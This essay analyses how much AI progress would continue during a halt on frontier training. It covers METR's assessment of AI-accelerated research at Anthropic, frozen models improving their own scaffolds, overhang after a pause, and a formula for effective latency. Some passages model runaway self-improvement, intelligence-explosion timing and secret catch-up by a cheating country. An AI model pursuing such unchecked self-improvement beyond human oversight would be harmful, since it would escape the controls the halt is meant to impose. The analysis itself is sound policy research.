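Tadepalli infers the growth of research compute from Anthropic's incentives. Chips are scarce, and Anthropic has to buy extra ones for experiments or take them from training or customers, so its research compute may have grown less than proportionally. His conclusion still holds if the shortfall was moderate. If AI made the researchers 2.5 times as productive, AI's share drops below half once research compute has roughly doubled.

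The two sides disagree less than the percentages imply. If Anthropic bought more research chips because AI had made them worth buying, AI was a cause of that growth too. The effect of a halt depends on which inputs remain. A halt that does not restrict experiments would preserve the whole speed-up, regardless of what caused it. If Tadepalli is right, limits on research compute would remove much more of the speed-up than METR's 80% implies. He concludes that regulators should favour such limits.

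The same calculation applies to proposals that would let companies train new models but stop training runs from growing. Progress would lose the two fifths of the old pace that came from larger runs, but research would still supply 1.6 times the old pace. That is four fifths of the current pace, and faster than progress in 2024 and 2025, when runs were still growing. The true figure is likely to be lower, because some of the research contribution probably depends on larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for older methods.

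*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be the automation of research rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

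In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

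### Staff surveys and counts of code

Anthropic employees' own estimates are far higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

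"Productivity" has no agreed meaning here. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition for Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain. The AI help would have to be worth as much as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings, thinking and writing, four times as fast. Greenblatt considered a gain of that size very unlikely. A programmer who writes code ten times faster but spends half the day on other work finishes the day's work less than twice as fast.

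Counts of code support a more modest gain. Thomas Kwa of METR asked what the eightfold rise in merged code implies about a researcher's total output, if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Every standard economic model he tried gave more than a twofold gain from coding agents alone. In the simplest model, output is the product of coding and other work, each raised to a power. If the power for coding is one third, eight times as much code doubles the output (8^(1/3) = 2), and a larger power gives a larger gain.

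Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and only Claude had checked his mathematics. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Research as a whole would also speed up by less than researchers' productivity rises, because experiments still need chips.

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from this data that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year.

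Such an extrapolation assumes that new models keep arriving. Over the same months, Anthropic both trained better models and gave existing ones more to do, and the index cannot separate the effects of the two. During a halt, only the expanded use of existing models could continue.

### When the research models stop improving

If a company halts all training, its best model stops improving but continues to help with research as much as before. If AI had doubled the pace of research at Arden, for example, research there would continue at the doubled pace, but without the regular increases that came with each new model.

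The lost increase can be large. If, for illustration, better models would have doubled researchers' productivity every six months, then using Greenblatt's exponents, the pace of research would have risen by 46% every six months. After a twelve-month halt, Arden's researchers would be working no slower than on the day it began, but less than half as fast as they would have been without it.

Research may also yield less as it goes on. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. If a team with constant output needed six months for one doubling, it will need a year for the next and two years for the one after. AI companies have so far made up for harder problems with more staff, more chips and better models. A halt ends the supply of better models, so companies have to rely on hiring and buying chips.

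The increase continues after a halt begins, because a company needs time to make full use of a new model. METR's assessment covers three unreleased Anthropic models, which The Indian Express lists under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026, respectively. If Anthropic had halted all training at the end of October, its staff would have had only a few weeks to learn what Model 4 could do, and even less time if the company required a waiting period before using new models for research.

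Suppose that Arden's newest model makes people who use it fully 3.5 times as productive, that the previous model made them twice as productive, and that half the staff have switched when the halt begins. Average productivity rises from 2.75 to 3.5 as the other half switch, which speeds up research by about 14%. The speedup stops growing once everyone has switched. It would be larger if researchers had to reorganise their work to benefit, for example by learning which experiments they can leave to the model overnight.

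### Extra copies on the freed chips

Moving the chips used for final training runs to experiments would speed up research only a little. Using those chips to run more copies of the best model as researchers could speed it up more, if a company spends much less on research agents than on experiments.

Suppose Arden has 100 units of research and development compute and spends 20 on final runs, 70 on experiments and 10 on running models as research agents. After the halt, it can raise experiments from 70 units to 90 or triple the number of agents. The table compares these options under different assumptions, using Greenblatt's exponents except in the last row.

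| Use of the freed chips | Assumption | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| More experiments | None beyond the formula | 12% faster |
| Three times as many agents | AI supplies all the labour and every copy counts in full | 83% faster |
| Three times as many agents | Human and AI labour have equal weight | 35% faster |
| Three times as many agents | Equal weight, and three times the copies do 1.7 times the useful work | 16% faster |
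| Three times as many agents | Labour cannot replace experiments at all | No change |

The second row can't be achieved while people choose the questions and judge the results. Tripling the number of agents doesn't triple the time these people have, so they soon have more results than they can check.

Useful work also grows more slowly than the number of copies. Redwood Research defines productivity in terms of people working faster, but freed chips give a company more workers at the same speed. Ten agents cannot run ten experiments at once if each depends on the result of the last. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar ideas and make similar mistakes, as 30 programming agents often did in tests by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues.

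The last row comes from Whitfill and Wu's estimate that labour may be unable to replace near-frontier experiments. In that case Arden should keep the same number of agents. Nobody outside the companies knows which row is most accurate, and a real company would probably divide the freed chips between experiments and agents.

### Whether frozen models could keep speeding up research

In normal development, models help to find better algorithms, the company uses those algorithms to train a better model, and that model finds the next improvement sooner. According to the subtitle of Cotra's essay, if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. A halt to all training breaks this loop, because the company can no longer use better algorithms to train a better model. A halt to pre-training alone leaves much of the loop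 intact, because reinforcement learning continues.

Smaller feedback loops continue even after a halt to all training. A frozen model can improve its own research scaffold, then use the better scaffold to look for further improvements. It can also help engineers reduce the compute needed for inference, so the same chips can run more copies of it. Both increase the amount of research the frozen model does.

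Whether this leads to a lasting acceleration depends on how fast improvements get harder to find. In the most favourable case, the model does all the research labour, and each doubling of its useful output raises the pace of research by 46% if the supply of chips for experiments stays the same. The next doubling then comes sooner only if it takes less than 46% more research than the last one. If the first doubling takes six months and each one needs 20% more research than the one before, the next two take 4.9 and 4.0 months, and progress keeps speeding up. If each needs twice as much research as the one before, the next two take 8.2 and 11.2 months, and progress slows down.

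The condition is stricter while people still do part of the labour. If human and AI labour have equal weight, doubling the model's output raises the pace by only 21%, so the next improvement must take less than 21% more research to meet it.

No one has measured how fast the difficulty rises for a frozen model, but the limited evidence suggests that it rises quickly. In Xu's experiment, models that rewrote their own scaffolds matched good human engineers within five rounds but hardly passed them. There are also limits to how cheap inference can get. A company that stores each weight in 8 bits can halve that at most three times, and the model usually gets worse well before the third halving. Training a smaller model to imitate the large one would save far more, but the halt may forbid it because it is a training run.

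Research agents are also hard to improve automatically because research is hard to score. Xu's models could see whether a task had succeeded and change the scaffold accordingly. An agent that proposes a new training method may have to wait weeks for an experiment, and the method's value may only become clear in a frontier run, which the halt prevents. The agents would probably get better at the parts with quick feedback, such as writing correct code and keeping experiments running. As those parts get faster, choosing the right question and judging the answer take up a larger share of the time.

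METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months. METR is not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The finding is also about a company that keeps training new models.

The effect of a halt could therefore depend heavily on its timing. If it begins while models still need people to choose the questions and judge the answers, extra copies and better scaffolds speed up only part of the work. If it begins after a company has trained a model that can do all of the research, human labor no longer limits the copies, and the chips freed from training speed up progress much more. The main remaining limit would then be the number of chips available for experiments, which a halt on training alone would not restrict.

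## Gains that stay stored until training resumes

A trained model's weights are fixed, so a better training algorithm doesn't improve it. A cleaner dataset improves only models trained on it, and faster training code helps only if there is a training run to speed up.

Other discoveries take effect at once. More efficient inference cuts costs immediately, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes, and better scaffolds help as soon as a company uses them.

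Some methods of making inference cheaper also have to wait until training resumes. Multi-query attention saves memory, but it is part of a network's design, so a company generally has to train a model with it to get the benefit. Arden could still use quantization during the halt because it works on existing weights.

### The overhang argument

Some people argue that these stored gains make a halt dangerous because progress will jump when the halt ends. They call the potential for such a jump an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as how much leading companies could quickly increase their systems' capabilities, especially through larger training runs, if they wanted to and were allowed to.

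During a halt to training, researchers keep finding better algorithms and factories keep making chips. When the halt ends, companies can use all of these accumulated gains in their first new runs. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and a company's stock of chips quadruples, a run after a one-year halt could have about twelve times the effective compute of the last run before it. Capabilities might then advance in months as much as they otherwise would have in years, leaving safety researchers little time to study each new generation of models and governments little time to react.

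Sam Altman used the hardware overhang argument in 2023 as a reason for OpenAI to move quickly. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This is evidence about how seriously he took the argument, but the argument could still be correct.

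The current version concerns Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that computing power would accumulate throughout. If the agreement broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would happen 25 times faster than it otherwise would. In 2040 it would happen about 600 times faster, so a year-long process could take a day.

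Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought also worries that a country breaking the agreement could adopt all the forbidden algorithms almost immediately, and that the number of companies and countries with enough chips for a dangerous project would grow during the 2030s.

### Two simple models of the restart

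AI Impacts describes two extreme possibilities when a company resumes larger training runs. Progress may resume at its old rate, so capability is set back by the length of the pause. Or the company may catch up to where it would have been without the pause.

Suppose Arden's best model scores 60 on some index, the score normally rises by one point a month, and the company halts all training for twelve months. For simplicity, assume nothing else improves its systems during the halt. In the catch-up columns, Arden needs three months after the restart to use its stored gains. In the last column, those gains make up only half of the lost progress.

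| Months since the halt began | No halt | Old rate resumes | Full catch-up | Half catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 (training resumes) | 72 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 15 | 75 | 63 | 75 | 69 |
| 24 | 84 | 72 | 84 | 78 |

If the old rate resumes, Arden reaches every later score twelve months late. If it catches up fully, its score rises five points a month for three months, reaching 61 about eleven months late, 72 about two and a half months late, and 75 on the original date. In that case, the halt mainly delays the levels just above where it began. If the dangerous level is far above that, the halt barely delays reaching it and makes the approach five times faster.

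AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere in between but does not know where. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates one intermediate case. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts in virtually all cognitive work. It lasts 18 months at full speed. A company's compute doubles every six months, even during a pause, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute used for research, so it doubles every twelve months for a model of given capability. If the company pauses for d months at the start, it reaches the end of the period after T months, where

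2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(d/12) − 1

The table gives the results for several lengths of pause.

| Pause at the start | Time from restart to the end of the period | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 1 year | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 43 months |

A pause always adds time overall, but the longer it lasts, the faster development goes afterward. The size of this effect depends heavily on the assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If it rose in direct proportion instead, the same formula with a six-month doubling time would cut the 18 months to less than two days after a five-year pause. Nobody has measured this relationship well, and no company could complete a frontier training run in two days. These large speed-ups, like Forethought's, are therefore better read as a warning about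 the direction of the effect than as forecasts.

A pause can reduce risk even if development is faster afterward. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75%, even if safety research achieves nothing during the pause, because the company then moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster and spends less time operating each model. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company spends it running a more dangerous model. Both results assume that the danger of training stronger models depends on how far capability advances, regardless of speed. People who worry about overhang believe that the same advance is more dangerous when it happens faster. If they are right, even an early pause could do harm.

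A company also doesn't have to use all its extra compute to catch up. After a one-year pause in this scenario, it could repeat the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. A company competing with others would have little reason to do this, so a government would probably have to require it.

### How much a halt stores

Critics of the overhang argument reply that a halt also slows the accumulation of unused gains. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 essay, predicts less investment in chip design, chip production, research and supporting infrastructure, and fewer people entering the field. The prediction is strongest for a halt that covers research. If algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes, a halt that also cut that compute would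 leave fewer new algorithms to use when training resumes.

A halt to frontier training alone would let much larger gains build up for use when training resumed. Researchers could still run the smaller experiments that produced many past innovations, and AI systems would help them. Customers would also keep buying inference, which needs chips. OpenAI was already short of chips to serve its customers in September, so it would probably have kept buying more even without a new model to train.

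*Against "argument from overhang risk"* treats a recent chip shortage as strong evidence against a sudden jump when training resumes, because a pause would not remove every bottleneck. One reader argued the opposite: if chips limit progress, a pause during which chips keep improving should cause a spike. In the reader's example, three new generations of graphics chips, each four times as good as the last, arrive during a three-year pause, so the same money then buys 64 times as much computation.

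Gan's estimate, which assumes that computing power grows fourfold a year, is far too high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, or 2.2-fold over three years. Most of the growth Gan assumes would therefore have to come from companies buying about three times as many chips each year as the year before. Those purchases depend on investors, who might spend less if they expected a long halt, so the hardware overhang is much less certain than the improvement of chips suggests.

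A government could also limit the stored gain directly. In the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, describe a pause of about ten years in which manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Far less training hardware would accumulate, though researchers could still develop algorithms to use when training resumes. The new chips would also provide more computing power for running existing models, so the plan would reduce the stored gain but increase the gain during the halt.

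### Why companies may not catch up fully

Some steps have to happen one after another. AI Impacts argues that a training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the developer had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier, because developers learn from each run. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues more generally that large parts of an overhang may take nearly as long to use up after a pause as without one.

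During a halt, nobody can find out which of the ideas that looked good in small experiments will fail in large runs. A company that restarts after three years will have a long list of methods it has never tried together at frontier scale. Some will fail, and engineers will need time and failed runs to learn which.

A halt also interrupts some of the ways that AI progress leads to further progress. New models bring in revenue, attract researchers and help with research, and AI Impacts concludes that losing these effects makes a full catch-up less realistic. The loss would be smaller if only training were halted, because existing models would still earn money and assist researchers.

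Much also depends on how fast a company can use its stored gains. The essay on overhang risk argues that if the last stretch before superintelligence would take only a couple of years anyway, safety researchers would lose much time only if companies used up the overhang within months, which they probably couldn't do. That conclusion seems too optimistic for the first new model, since a single pre-training run can combine the extra chips with the best-tested stored algorithms. A jump of several generations within months is less plausible, because each generation takes time to train, test and learn from.

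The effect of stored gains also depends on how long the halt lasts. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next pre-training run leaves its researchers and chips in place and skips no generation of models. Stored gains may make up for much of that delay. After a halt of several years, the company would have more stored gains to use, but its experience with large runs would be less recent.

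### Halts that end on conditions

The overhang argument assumes that a halt ends suddenly. AI Impacts points out that if a limit on training compute is stable and nobody can evade it, the overhang doesn't matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a halt, which would last until adequate safety measures exist, potentially for decades. If it worked as intended, companies would use the stored gains only once they knew how to do so safely.

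Such a halt could still end if a court struck down the law behind it, a government repealed that law, or news of a foreign breakthrough made it politically impossible to continue. A halt that collapsed after twenty years would release far more stored progress than one that collapsed after two. AI Impacts therefore advises policymakers to plan what follows a limit on training compute, for instance by raising the limit gradually.

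### What happened with other technologies

AI Impacts also looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. It surveyed several hundred graphs of progress, drawn from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries. It searched for a pause with an outside cause, such as a war or a law, followed by unusually fast growth as the technology absorbed improvements made elsewhere during the pause.

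It found one such case, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers then developed jet engines for aircraft, but significant progress on the record did not resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it. Speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again.

Other cases resembled an overhang but had different causes. Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators slowed and then sped up because engineers had exhausted one design and needed time to develop the next. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but the survey found no usable data on production costs before and after Prohibition. Readers suggested the naval treaties between the world wars, after which the United States built aircraft carriers very rapidly. The reply was that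 the available data on navies was unreliable and that countries build warships mainly in response to the international situation.

Nuclear power offers a comparison for how much lost progress people expect an industry to recover. Its costs fell in the 1960s and rose when safety rules became stricter. Even advocates of looser rules do not expect the industry to recover all its lost progress. They hope for costs about ten times lower than today's, whereas costs would be a million times lower if the 1960s trend had continued to the present.

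The survey concludes that overhang is uncommon and suggests three reasons. Governments seldom lift bans completely. For example, scientists replaced the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments with strict guidelines. Investors and talented people also leave a restricted field, and demand falls for the technology's inputs.

The AI Impacts survey is weak evidence about AI. It includes many graphs but very few pauses with an outside cause, and the one clear case showed partial catch-up. One reader objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, while AI progress may be limited by computing power, which will become cheaper whether or not a pause happens.

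Whether demand would keep chip development going also depends on the kind of halt. Land speed record cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the end of record attempts did not slow engine development. AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, which suggests that a halt to all AI work would slow chip development considerably. If the halt covered only training, the same companies would still want chips for inference, so chip development would slow less.

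### Stored gains and effective latency

Stored gains do not count toward effective latency as long as every developer observes the halt, so effective latency is the same in both of AI Impacts' models in the example with Arden's scores. But Arden is twelve months late in reaching a score of 72 in one model and about two and a half months late in the other. Estimating how long a halt delays progress therefore requires a separate estimate of what happens after it.

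The stored gains matter immediately if some developers keep training. Suppose Arden halts alone and its researchers publish a pre-training method that needs a third of the usual compute. A competitor can use it in its next run, and the best model in the world improves while Arden's does not. Followers already benefit from the leaders' work. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Part of the difference comes from efficiency methods that American companies have already shown to work.

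Chips stored during a halt would also let a participant that cheats advance faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both pause, with one six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret development to reach the leader's frozen capability. Because its compute keeps growing during the pause, it would need only 5.7 months after 24 months of compliance, even though the capability gap is unchanged. The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and respond, so deterring it requires more monitoring. With the costs in Gan's example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries until about month 19, or until month 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

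## How many months the remaining progress adds to a halt

A short formula gives the effective latency of a halt:

effective latency = T + R/g

T is the time until training stops, R is the residual progress, and g is the normal rate of progress just before the decision. R and g both measure progress in powers of ten of effective compute, so that separate gains add instead of multiplying. A gain of 1 is the improvement that a tenfold increase in training compute would have produced.

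Part of R runs out and part continues. If S is the one-off part, and the continuing part accumulates at a fraction f of the normal rate, a halt of t months brings a gain of S + f × g × t. Dividing by g gives

effective latency = T + S/g + f × t

Stored gains have no term in the formula.

S/g stops growing once the one-off gains are used up, but if f is above zero, f × t grows for as long as the halt lasts. The order then slows progress to a fraction f of its old speed without ending it. With f at 0.25, a four-year halt would still bring a normal year's progress, plus whatever the one-off gains add.

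### A six-month halt

Suppose every company stops pre-training and post-training for six months but continues inference, research and work on scaffolds. The inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the formula behaves.

Training compute normally grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggested that companies might sustain this pace for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. Better algorithms also make each unit of compute three times as effective every year. Normal progress therefore multiplies effective compute by 15 a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude.

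In the low case, existing models have an unused one-off gain of 1.2 times, which is 0.08 powers of ten, or 0.8 months of normal progress. In the high case, the unused gain is 2 times, worth 3.1 months. According to a guest post by Henry Josephson for Epoch AI, Amodei has said that training improvements of about 1.2 times are frequent and those of about 2 times are occasional. Most training improvements would have to wait until the halt ended, so his remark is evidence only that gains of this size are common in AI research.

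The fraction f is 0.1 in the low case and 0.4 in the high case. The last two columns of the table repeat the high case with algorithms improving sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for frontier models.

| | Low case | High case | High case, sixfold algorithms | Sixfold algorithms, larger f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal progress a year | 15 times | 15 times | 30 times | 30 times |
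| One-off gain | 1.2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Fraction f | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| Months from the one-off gain | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Months from continuing gains | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Total | 1.4 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

The totals leave out T, the time between the decision to halt and the end of training. Arden's runs end on the evening of the decision, so T adds almost nothing in that case. If a government needs six weeks to get its order through the courts while training continues, T adds about a month and a half to the total in every column.

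If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, normal progress is 30-fold a year. A doubling then equals fewer months of normal progress, and the high case falls from 5.5 months to 4.8. But faster algorithms may also raise f. The value of 0.4 is nearly the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms when they improve threefold a year (log 3 / log 15 = 0.41). With sixfold algorithms that share is 0.53, and using it for f raises the total to 5.6 months.

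An f of 0.4 therefore means that existing models benefit from every new algorithm as soon as someone finds it. That overstates the benefit under a halt to all training, but it is more plausible under a halt to pre-training alone, which lets reinforcement learning continue.

Without the halt, capability would have risen by six months' worth of progress. The halt avoids 4.6 months of that in the low case and about two weeks in the high case. The table shows effective latency for longer halts, again without T.

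| Length of halt | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 months | 5.5 months |
| 1 year | 2.0 months | 7.9 months |
| 2 years | 3.2 months | 12.7 months |
| 5 years | 6.8 months | 27.1 months |

The one-off gain accounts for more than half of the total at six months but only about an eighth after five years. The formula gives implausible results for very short halts. In the high case, a three-month halt would bring 4.3 months of progress, so existing models would improve faster than the industry normally progresses by training new ones. Engineers could achieve that only if the halt freed a great many staff and chips for work on scaffolds, and even then they would need time to find the gains.

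### Gains that the estimate may count twice

Companies were already improving their scaffolds every year before any halt, so the normal trend in capability includes those gains, but the 15-fold figure leaves them out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives Anthropic's figure of threefold a year for improvements after pre-training. Including it raises normal progress to 45-fold a year, or 1.65 powers of ten, which makes an unused doubling worth 2.2 months instead of 3.1. An estimate that counts scaffold gains in R but not in g therefore overstates how many months of normal progress continue after the halt.

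The same gain can also be counted twice in R. If an engineer connects a better search tool in the third month, that tool belongs either to the backlog of unused gains or to the continuing stream, but not to both. If improvements after pre-training continue at their usual threefold a year and everything else stops, f is 0.29 (log 3 / log 45), and a six-month halt brings 1.7 months of progress. A separate backlog worth a doubling would raise the total to 3.9 months, but if the usual work would have produced that doubling anyway, the total stays at 1.7. Even 1.7 months is probably too high, because Anthropic's threefold figure includes fine-tuning on better data, which this halt forbids.

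The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a check that does not depend on the 15-fold assumption. On average across the Llama families, doubling training compute raises a model's score by 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.116 units. Ho and colleagues found that frontier scores rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A doubling therefore equals 2.5 months of normal progress, or between 2.1 and 3.1 months across the interval. The 2.5-month estimate is close to the corrected figure of 2.2, though the Llama families differ enough to move it by a month either way.

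The number of months also depends on the pace of progress just before the halt. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. If g doubles and R stays the same, every figure in the tables halves. The systems would be just as capable at the end of the halt, and the number of months would fall only because the same progress takes less time at the faster pre-halt pace. A company that reports effective latency should therefore publish R as well.

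### Dangerous abilities and thresholds

Davidson and colleagues found with Toolformer that a compute-equivalent gain may hold only for some tasks. Suppose engineers give a model a tool for finding software flaws, which produces a 20-fold gain for cyberattacks and none for biology or mathematics. At the 15-fold annual rate, that gain is worth 13 months of normal progress in cybersecurity, but it would hardly change an average over many fields.

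A single score can hide such differences even between ordinary models. Ho and colleagues fitted their index to 38 benchmarks, then compared each model's actual results with what its overall score predicted. Some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If models from different companies already specialise this much, a company that spends a halt building tools for one purpose could produce a much more specialised system without changing its index score by much.

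A small gain can matter if it carries a system past a threshold. If an attack on a computer network takes 20 steps and every step must succeed, a model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes the whole attack in about 12% of attempts (0.9^20). Raising its success rate per step to 95%, a gain of five points on a benchmark of single steps, roughly triples that to 36%.

The same gains look smaller when measured by time horizon, the length of task a system can complete half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and finds that time horizon is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.454. At that rate, doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, so a ten-hour horizon would become nearly 14 hours. Whether this is dangerous depends on what an attacker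 could do with the extra hours. A government setting a safety buffer should base it on tests of the specific ability it is worried about, and use the estimate in months as a rough guide to how soon the buffer will run out.

### Published models that freeze computing power

In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 September 2026, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked almost exactly the question that effective latency is meant to answer. The post describes a world in which frontier training stops but people can still change scaffolds, workflows and data centres. Each team could also fine-tune existing models with perhaps a hundredth of their original training compute a year. Charlie_Guthmann asked how much this would slow capability growth over one year, five years or longer, and reported having seen no great analysis of the question.

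Several published models come close to describing a halt, but they fix or cut computing power and let companies continue to train. Their results for a halt depend heavily on how they treat existing AI models.

Many forecasters calculate a model's effective compute by multiplying two totals. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes this method in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and in GATE, which convert research into software efficiency and multiply that by training compute. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* objects that multiplying in this way applies today's algorithms to computation that companies spent years ago. It proposes adding up the computation as companies spend it:

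E = ∫ A(u) × c(u) du

where E is effective compute, c(u) is the rate of spending on training at time u, and A(u) is the efficiency of the algorithms in use at that time.

Suppose Arden has used 100 units of training compute at an efficiency of 1 when a one-year halt begins, and its researchers triple the efficiency during the halt. Multiplying total compute by the new efficiency gives 300 units of effective compute, although Arden trained nothing during the halt. Counting each unit at the efficiency it was used with leaves Arden at 100. If Arden then trains with 10 more units under the new algorithms, this second method gives 130.

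In the six-month example, multiplying gives an f of 0.41, while adding up gives zero for training algorithms, leaving only progress from scaffolds, prompts and extra inference. Adding up describes a halt to all training much better, but it treats all past and future training as one continuous run, whereas companies sometimes start again from scratch.

The essay uses its formula to estimate what happens when a company's research and training compute falls to a tenth and stays there. Progress immediately slows tenfold, then partly recovers because better algorithms make each remaining unit of compute more useful. After this recovery, progress is about six times slower than if compute had stayed at its old level, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. In a simulation where the cut came two years before AI could automate coding, progress was about five times slower. The slowdown would be larger when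 compared with today's growing compute. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. Another important input, how strongly research depends on experiment compute, comes from a poll of AI researchers.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* forecasts the slowest progress under a plain freeze. In the main version of its model, progress slows towards zero once compute stops growing. An appendix adds the number of research staff, which has been growing 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI. With staff included, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%. The relationship is linear, so stopping compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 90%.

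That tenth applies to the long run. Algorithmic progress on a company's existing research compute slows gradually, because each advance makes the next one harder to find. Suppose efficiency is growing 3.5-fold a year when research compute freezes, and each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. By the same growth equation, algorithmic progress would still run at about 61% of its original speed after six months and 28% after two years, and it would keep slowing without ever stopping. A short freeze therefore has a higher f than a long one, and calculating f × t with an f from the early months overstates progress in later years.

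The same paper also projects that if OpenAI's compute merely grows more slowly, as the company forecast in 2025, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. More demanding levels would be delayed longer, because the effect of a slowdown grows the longer it lasts.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that with a training budget fixed at 10^18 operations, algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every eight. Almost all of that improvement comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Efficiency would grow 1.9-fold a year, which is 24% of the normal 15-fold pace on a log scale. Without another invention as important as the Transformer, the percentage would be far lower.

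Experiments by Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab also suggest a low rate. The team added three methods that work at any size to a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million weights, and together they improved it as much as 3.5 times more compute would. The methods appeared between 2016 and 2022, so the gain averages about 1.2-fold a year, or 8% of the normal pace. This is a floor for progress at constant scale, because the three methods are only a small sample of what researchers found in that time. The test covered only pre-training.

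| Source | What the calculation holds fixed | Progress that remains |
|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Research and training compute stop growing; staff still grow | About 10% of the normal pace in the long run |
| *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* | Research and training compute fall to a tenth, then stay there | 13% to 29% of the pace with full but frozen compute |
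| Forethought | Training budget stays at 10^18 operations | About 24% of the normal pace |
| Ho and colleagues | Training runs stop growing | Slightly more than half of the normal pace |

The high figure from Ho and colleagues assumes that algorithms and data keep improving at their past rate, which includes improvements that depended on larger runs and more research compute. The other estimates leave out some of those improvements, which probably explains most of the gap.

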